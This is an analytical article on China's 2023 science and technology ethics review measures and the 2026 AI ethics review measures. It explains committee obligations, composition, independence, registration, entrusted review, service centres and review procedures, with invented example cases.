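# Ethics committees under China's 2023 Measures for Ethical Review of Science and Technology Activities

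## Which institutions must set up an ethics committee

An ethics committee is a panel of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and people from outside the institution that reviews a research project before it begins and decides whether it may go ahead. Hospitals in many countries have long had such panels, mainly to protect patients in trials. China extended the model to science and technology in general when the Measures for Ethical Review of Science and Technology Activities (Trial), or 2023 Measures, took effect on 1 December 2023. The measures apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies, and they cover artificial intelligence as well as medicine.

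Ten bodies issued the 2023 Measures. The official text, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), names them: the ministries of science, education, industry and agriculture, the National Health Commission, three national academies, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. The text is dated 7 September 2023, and the science ministry published it on 8 October. "Trial" in the title means that the issuers expect to revise the rules, but compliance is still required. The covering notice directs its recipients to implement the text, and the final article sets a starting date but no end date. The Measures rank below statutes and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet.

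The 2023 Measures grew out of two earlier documents. The 2021 revision of the Science and Technology Progress Law called for a fuller system of ethics rules, according to *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》* by the Han Kun lawyers Gu, You and Zheng (2023). In March 2022, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics because institutions and rules were incomplete and development was uneven across fields, according to the text in Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022). The Measures gave research managers a procedure to follow, which neither earlier document had done. In Li's *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D* (2023), a science ministry official described the Measures as generic rules with the same basic requirements for every sector.

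### Projects and institutions

Whether a project needs review and whether an institution needs a committee are separate questions, and commentary on the 2023 Measures often runs them together. Article 2 settles the first. In the English of CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, it covers:

- research with human participants, including tests, surveys and observational studies, and work that uses human biological samples or personal data;
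- research with laboratory animals;
- research that involves neither people nor animals directly but may raise ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development;
- anything else for which a law, an administrative regulation or another national provision requires ethics review.

The first item covers even a software firm that never meets a research participant, if it uses personal data. The last item brings in requirements from other regulations. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, counts among these the rules on human genetic resources and the provisions that require operators of recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis" services (synthetic text, images, audio and video) to have a system for ethics review.

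Article 4 makes every university, research institute, hospital and company responsible for managing its own ethics review. An institution must set up a committee if it works in life sciences, medicine, artificial intelligence or a similar field and its research also involves a "sensitive area" of science and technology ethics (科技伦理敏感领域). Other institutions with projects to review may set up a committee if their circumstances warrant it.

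A project may need ethical review even if its institution is not required to have an ethics committee. Under Article 13, the institution then commissions another qualified committee in writing to review the project.

### The undefined "sensitive area"

Applying Article 4 requires knowing what a "sensitive area" is, but the 2023 Measures do not define the term, although Article 52 defines "ethical risk", "minimal risk" and "local". The list of fields is also open-ended, because it ends with the Chinese for "and so on" after artificial intelligence.

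Lawyers and other commentators interpret the duty differently. Gu, You and colleagues (2023), in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, read it as covering companies whose business touches a sensitive area and which also have a considerable need for review, such as developers of new drugs and medical devices. The "considerable need" condition is their addition and does not appear in Article 4. They admit that the named fields are too broad to mark a boundary, and they hoped the science ministry would draw one in later guidance. Zhong Lun goes further and treats the field alone as enough, saying that enterprises in life sciences, medicine and AI have a legal obligation to form a committee. The summary at the head of CSET's translation instead drops the field condition, so that any organisation doing "potentially ethically problematic" research would need a committee. *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management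 of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023), a *China Daily* report, keeps both conditions and describes the research subjects as "ethically sensitive". That wording is closest to the Chinese, though it is also undefined.

Zhong Lun's reading is hard to reconcile with the wording, because the clause about sensitive research would have no effect if working in AI were enough to require a committee. But the firm also says that a functioning committee has become an important criterion when the authorities assess an AI company's application to register an algorithm. A company may therefore want a committee even if Article 4 doesn't require one.

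The appendix to the 2023 Measures helps clarify which research counts as sensitive under Article 4. It lists seven kinds of research that must go through expert re-examination, a second review organised by the provincial department or national ministry in charge. They include clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces, algorithmic models able to mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. Such work is almost certainly sensitive, but the category is probably broader than the list. Article 25 reserves the list for emerging research with relatively large ethical risks, and the drafters could have referred to the appendix in Article 4 if they had meant the two to coincide.

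### Hospitals and Article 54

This question hardly matters for most hospitals because of Article 54. If a national ministry has its own special rules on committees or ethics review in its field, those rules prevail as long as they conform to the spirit of the 2023 Measures. The April 2023 draft had required that sector rules not fall below the general standard. Gu and colleagues observe that the softer final wording gives ministries more room to adjust how strict review is and leaves some uncertainty about which rules prevail.

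The main special rules in medicine are the Health Measures (*涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法*), which the National Health Commission issued in February 2023 jointly with the education and science ministries and the traditional medicine administration. Article 5 requires an ethics committee at medical institutions of level two or above (China grades hospitals from one to three), public health bodies at the level of a city with districts or higher, universities, and research institutes if they conduct life science or medical research involving humans. This duty applies whether or not the research is in a sensitive area, so even a level-two hospital running a small questionnaire study of its patients must have a committee. The list doesn't name companies, although it ends with "and other institutions", so a drug developer has to look to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures to determine whether it needs a committee.

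Gu and colleagues expect both sets of rules to apply to medical research on humans, with the health rules taking priority where the two differ, provided they conform to the "spirit" of the 2023 Measures. Article 32 of the Health Measures exempts some studies from review, for example those using anonymised data, provided they cause no harm and involve neither sensitive personal information nor commercial interests. The 2023 Measures have no matching exemption, a difference that could matter daily. Giving the health rules priority would preserve the exemption only if exempting a project conforms to the spirit of the 2023 Measures, and Article 2 of those Measures requires review. Under Article 53 of the Health Measures, high-risk medical projects on the national list must also meet the national requirements for that list. Animal experiments fall outside the Health Measures and stay under the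 2023 Measures.

The State Council's 2025 regulation on studying new biomedical technologies in patients and bringing them into clinical use, which took effect on 1 May 2026, also requires some hospitals to have an ethics committee. It governs medical techniques that act on human cells or molecules and that nobody has yet used clinically in China. Only a Class A tertiary hospital, the top grade, may carry out clinical research on them, and it must have both an academic committee and an ethics committee that meet the required standards (Article 11). Both committees must approve the research before it starts (Article 14). Hospitals that do not conduct such research gain no new duty. Since the regulation refers throughout to the hospital's own committees, commissioning an outside one would probably not suffice.

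### Must every AI developer have one?

Ten departments led by the industry ministry issued the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), or 2026 AI Measures, on 20 March 2026 with immediate effect, and the ministry announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) makes the bolder claim that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must now establish a committee.

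Article 9 is less sweeping. In the Chinese text, which the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprinted in *清风物语* (2026), institutions engaged in AI activities are to set up an AI ethics committee "in accordance with" the relevant requirements of Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. Geopolitechs' own translation also refers to Article 4. That article requires a committee only where research involves a sensitive area, so the natural reading is that the same limit applies under the AI rules.

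Article 9 can be read more strictly, as requiring every institution it covers to have a committee, though Article 12 counts against this. Article 9 applies to all institutions engaged in AI activities and uses the mandatory "shall", and a strict official could read its reference to Article 4 as describing how to set up the committee (independence, staff, funding) rather than who needs one. Even on this reading, the duty would not cover every AI developer, because Article 2 limits the 2026 AI Measures to AI work that may pose ethical risks or that other rules already subject to review. Under Article 12, the leader of a project at an institution with no committee applies to a service centre, an outside body that reviews AI projects on commission. That provision would be odd if having no committee were always a breach.

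The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes the 2023 Measures as the general foundation and lists where the new text refines them, including scope, application materials, the focus of review and use of the simplified procedure. The list does not include a committee duty for the whole AI industry, which would have been the largest change.

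The August 2025 draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required institutions "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up a committee. The final version dropped that condition, and Article 4 instead bases the duty on the subject matter of an institution's work. A small firm doing sensitive work can therefore no longer cite a lack of resources as a reason not to have a committee. Firms doing innocuous work have no clear duty to set one up, even if they are wealthy.

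Local authorities may yet define more exactly which institutions need a committee. Article 53 of the 2023 Measures allows provincial departments to write detailed rules, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that pilot regions are to refine theirs. Chongqing, a municipality with provincial rank, acted before the national AI rules existed. The Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作指引* (2024), in force since 1 February 2025, repeats the national categories of reviewable research and adds a separate one for AI. The AI category covers managing, developing, supplying and using AI, including sales, procurement and consumption, with no risk threshold. Read literally, it would require ethics review when an office buys a chatbot subscription. Probably no one intended this, and Article 27 describes the guidelines as general guidance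 that yields to laws, regulations and rules. Article 4 copies the national sensitive-area test for which institutions must set up a committee, and it doesn't define the term either.

### Four invented cases

A Class A tertiary teaching hospital, for example, tests a new drug on patients, studies old records, and plans to treat volunteers with their own cells, altered in a way never tried clinically in China. The Health Measures require the hospital to have a committee whether or not its research involves a sensitive area, and the State Council's regulation also requires one for the cell study. The drug trial and the cell study both need review. The records study should be exempt under the Health Measures if the records are anonymised and no commercial interests are involved, but nothing in the 2023 Measures confirms this.

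A company that trains a large model for a general chatbot with tens of millions of users must have the work reviewed because it uses personal data. The work's possible effects on public order would bring it within Article 2 in any case. The company almost certainly must set up a committee too, since AI is one of the fields the Measures name and a mass-market chatbot can plausibly influence public opinion, which would place it on the re-examination list. Some doubt remains because no article states that research on that list is sensitive research. A company that made only a code-completion model would have more room to argue that it doesn't need a committee.

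**A ten-person AI start-up** has a single product, which ranks job applicants from their CVs. The project needs review because it processes personal data, and biased rankings are the kind of harm the AI rules address. Whether the start-up needs its own committee is the hardest question of the four. Under Zhong Lun's reading, it does. Gu and colleagues would consider how much the firm has to review, which is one product. Under the text of the Measures, the answer depends on whether automated hiring is a sensitive area, and no national rule settles that. If it is not, the firm can send the project to a service centre, which is attractive because a committee needs at least seven members. If the start-up instead built software that predicts pump failures from vibration data, it would probably need neither review nor a committee under the national rules. In Chongqing, the separate AI category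 would still, on its face, require review.

An independent materials institute that develops ceramic coatings, without human participants, animals or personal data, does not have to set up a committee. Its ordinary work needs no review unless it threatens health or the environment. Article 9 of the 2023 Measures still calls for an ethical risk assessment of research activities, using a method that the institution's committee is supposed to write. It does not specify who writes the method if there is no committee. If the institute begins testing the coatings' toxicity on mice, those tests need review, which it can commission from outside. It is debatable whether the tests would also place the institute in a "similar field" with a sensitive subject, which would make a committee compulsory. If the same work were done in a laboratory at a university with a medical school, the university would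 already need a committee because of human research elsewhere on campus, since the duty rests on the institution and not on the laboratory.

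## Forming and registering a committee, or entrusting review to another

Under Article 7 of the 2023 Measures, an ethics committee must have at least seven members, whether the institution is required to have a committee or chooses to. They include a chair, deputy chairs, scientists who know the relevant field, and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. The committee must have members of both sexes and members from outside the institution. In ethnic autonomous areas, it also needs members who know local conditions. Members serve terms of up to five years, which can be renewed.

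As worded, Article 7 sets no proportions, so a committee of seven could have only one outsider and one woman, who could be the same person. Such a committee would find it hard to meet, though, because a review meeting needs five members drawn from the different categories in Article 7. The Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) takes those categories to include outsiders and both sexes in its own committee's charter, *中国科学技术大学苏州高等研究院科技伦理委员会章程* (2026). On that reading, no meeting can take place if the only outsider falls ill or has a conflict of interest.

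For AI projects, Article 10 of the 2026 AI Measures adds experts in AI technology and its applications to the usual ethicists and lawyers. A general committee that recruits these experts would probably qualify. Article 9's term "AI science and technology ethics committee" might suggest a second committee, but nothing in the text forbids a single committee from doing both jobs, and Article 10's other membership rules come from the 2023 Measures.

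Zhou, Sun and Zhou, in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024), a commentary in *Chinese Medical Ethics*, conclude that a hospital with a well-run committee generally doesn't need to form a new one. It must make sure that the existing committee covers science and technology ethics as well as medical ethics.

### What the committee does

Article 5 of the 2023 Measures gives a committee seven main duties:

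1. write and improve its own management rules and working standards;
2. advise on ethics and guide researchers in assessing the risks of their work;
3. review projects, then follow and supervise them as they run;
4. decide whether a proposed project is on the list for expert re-examination;
5. train its members in review and the institution's researchers in ethics;
6. receive complaints about research ethics and help investigate them;
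7. register and report, and cooperate with the competent authority.

A committee may therefore advise a researcher on a project's risks and later judge the same project. Its power to decide what is on the list matters because a project it wrongly leaves off never reaches the outside experts. Zhou and colleagues doubt that researchers and institutions will reliably identify projects that belong on the list on their own. They say researchers sometimes avoid review, knowingly or not, and badly managed institutions report projects late or miss them.

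Article 6 also requires the committee to write a charter and set rules on review, supervision, confidentiality, record-keeping and conflicts of interest, so that others can later trace how it reached a decision. The Suzhou institute instead drew up the charter itself, and a joint meeting of its Party and administrative leaders adopted it in January 2026. Other institutions probably do much the same, because a new committee can't easily write the document that creates it. The committee could revise the text afterwards, but the Suzhou charter has no amendment procedure.

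Members must be competent to review and have a good record of research integrity. Article 8 requires them to attend meetings on time, give independent opinions, withdraw when they have a conflict of interest and train regularly. It sets no minimum qualification or hours of training. Members must also keep confidential any state secrets, personal information, technical secrets and unpublished results they see. Confidentiality will matter particularly to companies, which must show unreleased work to at least one person employed elsewhere.

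### Independence from the institution

Article 4 requires an institution to provide the staff, office space and money that its committee needs, although the committee may stop the institution's own projects. The institution must also take "effective measures" so that the committee can work independently, but the article gives no examples.

The 2023 Measures contain some safeguards. Outsiders sit on the committee, members with a conflict of interest withdraw, Article 3 requires openness about the review system and procedures, and Article 47 makes it an offence to obstruct a review. But no article specifies who appoints or dismisses members, fixes the share of outsiders, keeps the institution's managers off the committee, or protects the committee's budget after it refuses an expensive project. The institution has to fill these gaps in its charter.

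The Suzhou charter covers most of these points. The institute's joint leadership meeting approves the candidates, the university's own ethics committee confirms them, and the institute then appoints them. To replace a member, the chair proposes a name, and more than half of all the members must agree before the proposal goes through the leadership meeting and the university committee. The institute funds the committee from its own budget. A secretary runs the committee's office, which belongs to the research department and initially decides whether a project needs review.

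The charter states that the committee must operate independently of applicants and researchers and avoid any improper influence. No administrator may approve a project that the committee has not agreed to, so the leadership cannot overrule a refusal.

The members are less secure, because the joint leadership meeting can remove them not only for neglecting their duties or hiding a conflict of interest, but also for "other reasons" that make them unable or unsuitable to serve. The charter gives the university's committee no part in a removal, so a leadership that wanted a more obliging committee could remove a member on its own. It would still need the university's committee to confirm the replacement.

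Conflict-of-interest rules do not solve this problem. Under the Suzhou charter, a member or adviser with an interest in a project must declare it and withdraw from the discussion and decision. The committee also examines the researchers' own conflicts and can impose restrictions. These rules work well for a member who belongs to the research team or owns shares in the sponsor, but they don't clearly cover an ordinary employee whose only stake in the project is that the employer badly wants it to go ahead.

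The best safeguard in the Suzhou arrangement is probably the university's ethics committee, which confirms appointments and receives an annual report. However, that committee is part of the same university, and an independent company has no such body above it. The independence of a company's committee depends mostly on its outside members and on how willing managers are to accept a refusal.

Where that willingness is missing, Zhou and colleagues write, many committees stamp funding applications without examining them in substance so that strict deadlines can be met, and sometimes there is no proper review after the grant arrives either. They give no figures for how common this is. If they are right, the shared wish to meet a deadline is usually a greater threat to independence than open interference by managers.

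The Suzhou charter also shows how quickly these documents can become outdated. The leadership adopted it two months before the 2026 AI Measures and issued it a month after them. It gives the committee authority over AI projects, but its membership clause repeats the general categories of the 2023 Measures and does not require a member who knows AI. The institute can correct this by appointing such members, without changing the charter.

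### Registration and annual reports

Under Article 43 of the 2023 Measures, an institution must register its committee on the national registration platform within 30 days of setting it up. It submits the list of members, the charter and the working rules, and must update them when they change. Under Article 44, it must also register each project on the list of high-risk research within 30 days of the project's ethics approval. Article 45 requires two reports by 31 March each year, one on the committee's work in the previous year and one on the progress of any listed projects. Both 30-day periods are counted in calendar days.

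Article 30 of the 2026 AI Measures applies the same duties to AI committees and listed AI projects. The science ministry must share the AI registrations with the other relevant departments.

*用户操作手册* (Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, 2023), the platform's user manual, explains how to register a committee. The platform has three parts, one each for the institution, its committee and its listed projects. An administrator at the institution creates a record for the committee and assigns someone to complete it. That person enters basic information and the members' details, uploads the attachments and returns the record to the administrator, who checks it and submits it to the science ministry.

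More people handle the record for a listed project. The administrator creates it, and a member of the research team adds the research plan and supporting documents. The committee then enters the outcomes of its own review and the expert re-examination. The administrator then either sends the record back for correction or submits it to the ministry. The platform also records whether the project has public funding.

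Officials at the competent authority can search and open all these records, but the manual describes no step where they approve or reject one. Registration therefore looks like a notification, and the 2023 Measures do not make it a condition for starting work. It shows that a committee has filed its papers, but is only weak evidence that the committee reviews projects well.

The National Health Commission already runs its own system for registering medical research, as do some provinces and cities. Zhou and colleagues warn that another platform could make hospitals enter the same information twice, which would add work for researchers and create more chances for data to leak. They also find it unclear whether a hospital and a partner outside medicine must each use both systems, or whether one registration is enough.

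Article 54, which gives priority to special rules from other ministries, probably does not help, because it covers setting up committees and reviewing projects but does not mention registration. The data-sharing duty in the 2026 AI Measures could spare hospitals some repetition, but only for AI projects and only if the departments connect their systems.

### Entrusting review to another committee

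Under Article 13 of the 2023 Measures, an institution must commission an outside committee in writing if it has no committee of its own or if its committee cannot handle a particular project. Researchers who belong to no institution (无单位人员) must commission a committee themselves.

CSET's English translation mistakenly merges the second and third cases into a single case of an institution that has no committee and "has no personnel to carry out S&T activities". An English reader could conclude that a company with researchers but no committee need not commission anyone to review its work, but the Chinese text requires it to do so.

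According to Zhou and colleagues, independent researchers previously had to attach themselves to an institution before they could do research at all. They may now go directly to a committee.

Article 13 does not specify who decides that a committee is unable to conduct a review, so the committee or its institution presumably has to acknowledge this. A fairly clear example would be a hospital committee with no AI specialist that is asked to review a diagnostic model. The Measures also require the outside committee to be "qualified" without listing the qualifications. Article 41 provides for a national certification scheme, which would help, and Zhou and colleagues note that several schemes already exist for medical committees. Without a certificate, an institution has to judge for itself whether the committee it commissions is qualified.

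An institution remains responsible when it commissions an outside review. Article 4 requires it to manage ethics review and makes no exception for commissioned work, and Article 49 makes it the first to investigate any violation. It must also register a listed project itself. The ten-person start-up from the earlier examples could therefore have its recruitment software reviewed externally, but it would still be answerable if it changed the software without telling the reviewers.

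Follow-up is the weak point of entrusting review to an outside committee. The committee that approved a project has to check on it, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or stop it. An outside committee depends heavily on what the project leader chooses to report. It can request documents, but it has no authority over another institution's staff or laboratories, and would probably need that institution or the competent authority to enforce an order to stop. An independent researcher has no institution that could enforce the order. Zhou and colleagues single out this case and regard both quality control and follow-up as unresolved problems.

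Zhou and colleagues report that drug companies rely mainly on hospitals for ethics review, and that hospitals concentrate on clinical trials. As a result, earlier research in the companies' own laboratories may also go unreviewed. A hospital's approval of a trial does not automatically cover that research, but the company could commission a review of it under Article 13.

### Service centres and the 2026 pilot

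An organisation can entrust review to another committee only if one is available to take it on. Zhou and colleagues point out that small research institutes and companies would struggle to run a committee on the scale of a hospital's, even though their work can carry serious risks. They propose regional committees organised by the provinces. The 2023 Measures mentioned specialised and regional review centres only as something to explore.

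The 2026 AI Measures formalise this idea in Article 11, which allows provincial departments and national ministries to set up service centres within existing organisations. The centres can review projects and offer training, advice and expert re-examination. They need full-time staff with the right skills, and they register and report each year, as institutions with committees do. The membership rules apply less strictly to centres, which "may refer to" the rules for committees when organising a review.

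For AI projects, the service centre may be the only outside reviewer allowed. Article 13 of the 2023 Measures would allow review by a committee at a nearby university, but Article 12 of the AI Measures mentions only service centres, both for institutions and for researchers without one. When two rules overlap, the more specific one would normally prevail, although one could argue that university committees are still allowed because the AI Measures supplement the general rules and do not expressly remove that option. A start-up would be wise to ask its provincial department before using a university committee.

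One centre may not provide both review and re-examination for the same project, because re-examination tests whether the first review was lawful and reasonable, and a centre should not judge its own work. Geopolitechs faithfully translates the Chinese as banning a centre from doing both "simultaneously". Read literally, the ban would cover almost nothing, because re-examination always comes after the first review. The sensible reading is that a centre may do only one of the two for any given project.

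The ban does not cover advice, so a centre could help a company prepare its application and then review it, perhaps for a fee, as the AI Measures have no rule on charges. An ordinary committee faces the same conflict of interest, but a centre that depends on clients for its income would have a stronger motive to keep them happy.

Such centres are still at an early stage. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, planned to speed up work on one in the second half of 2026, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). The centre would review AI projects and advise companies.

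The ministry had announced a pilot programme on 9 May 2026. Xinhua reports that it began in provinces with national AI pilot zones, and that its tasks include guiding institutions to form committees and exploring service centres. SESEC, a project that tracks Chinese standards for European standards bodies, gives the details in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). Each province was to nominate one or two cities to run the pilot from 1 June to 30 November. The cities were to direct institutions without a committee to a local centre, and provincial authorities were to conduct at least three expert re-examinations. The programme also aimed to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases.

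Three re-examinations in six months is a low target, enough to try out the procedure but not to show whether it can handle many projects. The results also warrant some caution because cities write their own summary reports and, according to SESEC, regions that do well receive publicity, favourable policies and funding.

At a press conference on 26 August, the ministry said only that it was organising AI ethics review in several cities, according to the *Beijing News* report *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). The pilot period has since ended, but no final results appear to have been published by early December 2026, so it is too early to tell how many small companies have found a centre to review their projects or how long they had to wait.

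### Joint projects and foreign partners

Institutions that work together on a project can avoid repeating the same review. Article 21 of the 2023 Measures allows the lead institution to arrange for the partners to coordinate their reviews and recognise each other's results. For example, if two universities with competent committees run a joint survey, one committee could review it and the other university could accept the decision.

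Recognition is optional and assumes that a competent committee among the partners has already done the review, whereas entrusting is compulsory and provides a review that would otherwise be missing. Even with recognition, each partner remains responsible under Article 4 for its own part of the research. Article 18 of the 2026 AI Measures also allows recognition for AI projects, but gives the lead institution no special role. Neither text covers what happens if a partner accepts the result but wants extra conditions, so partners would do well to settle this in their agreement.

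If a project covered by the 2023 Measures has a foreign partner, Article 12 requires it to pass the ethics review that each partner's country prescribes before work begins. A Shanghai hospital and a German university planning a joint study of patient data need Chinese approval and whatever approval German rules require. If the German committee approves first, the hospital's committee can read its reasoning but must still make its own decision.

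## Reviewing a project under the general, simplified and emergency procedures

Researchers first assess the risks of their own project. If their assessment places the project within Article 2 of the 2023 Measures, Article 9 requires the project leader to apply to the committee for review. A careless assessment can keep a project out of review, because no article expressly requires the committee to check projects that researchers have judged harmless.

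### The application file

The file describes the project's purpose, its necessity and any earlier ethics reviews. It sets out the research plan, the foreseeable ethical risks, the measures to control them, an emergency plan and the form in which the results will appear. The project leader adds proof of the participating institutions' legal status, details of the team's experience, ethics training and funding sources, and a declaration of conflicts of interest. The file also includes consent forms, evidence of where samples, data or animals come from, and a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

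For an AI project, Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures also requires an account of how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, what products it expects to make and who will use them. The risk assessment must cover the system's expected applications. The August 2025 draft, in CSET's translation, also included misuse and abuse, but the final version omits them. A company building a voice-cloning tool for audiobooks could therefore leave fraud out of its assessment, though a competent committee would probably ask about it, since Article 9 of the 2023 Measures lets committees request any further material they consider necessary.

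Under Article 10, the committee decides whether to accept the application, and if documents are missing it must list them all at once. This step has no deadline. The 30-day period for a decision starts only when the committee accepts the application, so an applicant with a slow committee may wait some time before it begins.

When the committee accepts an application, it also chooses the review procedure. Article 11 makes a full meeting the default. For AI projects, the committee considers how likely and how serious the ethical risks are, and whether there is an emergency.

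### What the committee examines

Article 15 sets some criteria for every project. The work must follow the ethical principles in Article 3, including fairness, openness and respect for life, and the team must have suitable qualifications and facilities. The research must have scientific and social value, its risks must be reasonable in relation to its benefits, and its plans for controlling risk must be workable. The committee also checks how the team will manage conflicts of interest.

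If people take part in the project, the committee examines how the team will recruit them, handle their samples and personal data, pay them, and treat or compensate them for injury. Vulnerable groups need special protection. The consent form must be complete and easy to understand, with an objective account of the risks.

*涉及人的生命科学和医学研究的伦理审查批准标准及审查要点探讨* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) turns the similar standards in the Health Measures into practical questions. High payments can induce people to take part and low ones are unfair, and the committee should not count payment as a benefit when weighing the risks. Reviewers should also ask who will seek consent, whether the setting protects privacy, and whether people will have enough time to decide.

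Animal experiments must follow the principles of replacement, reduction and refinement, which means using alternatives where possible, using fewer animals, and changing methods to cause less suffering. The animals must come from a lawful source, their care must meet welfare standards, and the laboratory must protect its staff and the public.

The team must comply with national rules on data security and personal information, and must design and use its algorithms in a way that is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. The official Chinese text also requires algorithms to meet "relevant national requirements", which CSET's translation omits, so an algorithm that breaks other national rules should also fail its ethics review.

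The 2026 AI Measures expand these brief tests into six criteria, which Geopolitechs translates in full:

| AI criterion | What the committee checks | Nearest test in the 2023 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; reasonable balance of risk and benefit | The same test, for every project |
| Fairness and justice | Choice of training data; system design; safeguards against bias, discrimination and algorithmic exploitation | Algorithms must be fair and just |
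| Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness in extreme conditions; users' ability to intervene; monitoring and emergency plans | Algorithms must be reliable and controllable |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of purpose, logic and risks; technical means of explaining the system | Algorithms must be transparent |
| Accountability and traceability | Logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems at each stage; staff qualifications | Staff qualifications only |
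| Privacy protection | Safeguards when collecting, storing, processing and using data | Compliance with personal information rules |

The clearest additions are explainability, logging and "algorithmic exploitation", which would cover, for instance, dispatch software that sets delivery riders impossible deadlines.

A committee could use the science ministry's guidelines for intelligent robots, issued on 30 November 2026, to decide what evidence of controllability to request. Developers of highly autonomous robots must define the boundary between the machine's own decisions and human supervision, and fix the points at which a person has to confirm an action, according to CCTV's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026). Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they must also provide for manual intervention and the transfer of control. A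 committee reviewing a warehouse robot could therefore ask for a list of the decisions the robot makes alone, test results with a sensor blocked or a person in its path, and a demonstration that an operator can stop it in time.

The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission's *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* (2026), on AI in medical imaging, is the best guide to traceability. Reviewers should check that the research records are complete and clear, including those of reliability tests and validation, and that the team has examined how the model performs on different equipment. For a model that finds tumours in CT scans, the committee could ask which version of the data trained each version of the model, who labelled the images, and how the results varied between scanners. It would also want proof that the hospitals supplying the scans had authorised their use. Investigators could later use such records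 to trace a missed tumour to a labelling error or an unfamiliar scanner.

### The general procedure

The chair or a designated deputy presides over the review meeting, and at least five members from the required categories must be present. The committee may call in the applicant to explain the plan. It may also invite advisers with no direct interest in the project, but they cannot vote.

Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says in Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026) that committees vary in ability and that a committee without an expert in the relevant field should at least engage an independent adviser. The adviser can explain a difficult system to the members, but the members still make the decision and may understand the system only partly.

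A decision under the 2023 Measures needs the agreement of at least two-thirds of the members present. Article 22 of the Health Measures requires the agreement of more than half of all members, present or not. If five members of an eleven-person committee attend, four votes are enough under the 2023 Measures. The Health Measures require six, so those five members could not approve a medical study even if they all agreed.

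| Members present, out of 11 | Votes needed under the 2023 Measures | Votes needed under the Health Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 (impossible) |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 11 | 8 | 6 |

The health rule is harder to satisfy than the two-thirds rule when few members attend, and easier when all do. If it takes priority under Article 54, a hospital committee must use different voting rules for a drug trial and an experiment on mice. The committee could avoid mistakes by requiring both majorities for every project. The 2026 AI Measures set no voting threshold, and their Article 35 applies the 2023 Measures to such gaps, so an AI project generally needs the approval of two-thirds of the members present.

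The two-thirds rule applies to every decision, including a refusal. If five members split three to two, they can neither approve the project nor reject it, and the Measures contain no article for resolving the deadlock. It would help for a committee to cover this in its working rules, for example by providing that the meeting adjourns until more members can attend.

Article 16 of the 2023 Measures gives the committee four possible decisions: approve, approve with modifications, require modifications and review the project again, or reject. The committee must specify any changes it requires and give reasons for a rejection.

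The 2026 AI Measures name only three decisions and omit approval with modifications. Geopolitechs translates the middle option as "approval after modification", but the industry ministry's explanation uses 修改后再审, which means "review again after modification". If a privacy notice had one unclear paragraph, a committee under the general rules could approve the project on condition that the paragraph was corrected, but a committee under the AI Measures would normally have to review the project again. The ministry's list ends with the Chinese for "and so on", which leaves a little room for conditional approval, but a company would be unwise to rely on it.

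The committee generally has 30 calendar days after accepting an application to decide on it. It can extend this period in special circumstances if it states the new time limit, and no article limits the length of the extension.

An applicant who disagrees with the decision can appeal in writing to the same committee, which must make a new decision if the grounds are sufficient. The 2023 Measures set no deadline for appealing. The 2026 AI Measures allow three working days from receipt of the decision and require a new decision within seven working days if the appeal succeeds. Three working days is very little time to answer a technical objection, especially if the team needs to run another test. Neither set of rules provides an appeal to a higher body.

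A follow-up review is generally due at least every 12 months. The committee checks whether the team has followed the plan, whether the safeguards work and whether the risks have changed. The project leader must promptly report any change that may affect the risks. The Health Measures also require medical researchers to report serious adverse events immediately. For AI imaging, the national guidelines direct reviewers to watch for "drift", a change in a model's performance after launch.

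### The simplified procedure

At least two members, chosen by the chair, can review a project without a full meeting on any of three grounds:

- its ethical risks are no greater than minimal risk;
- the team wants to make a minor change to an approved plan, and the change does not affect the balance of risk and benefit;
- the committee is following up a project that has had no major adjustment.

Article 52 defines minimal risk as the routine risk of daily life or risk equivalent to that of a health check-up. An anonymous survey about commuting would normally qualify, and so might a study that takes a small blood sample from healthy adults. The 2026 AI Measures keep the comparison with daily life but omit the check-up. Neither text specifies how to treat a tiny risk to each of several million users, which could add up to substantial harm.

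The test for simplified review of minor changes also differs slightly. Under the 2026 AI Measures, a change must not increase the ratio of risk to benefit, so a small improvement in safety qualifies. Read literally, the 2023 Measures would require a full meeting for the same improvement because it "affects" the ratio, although a sensible committee would be unlikely to insist on one.

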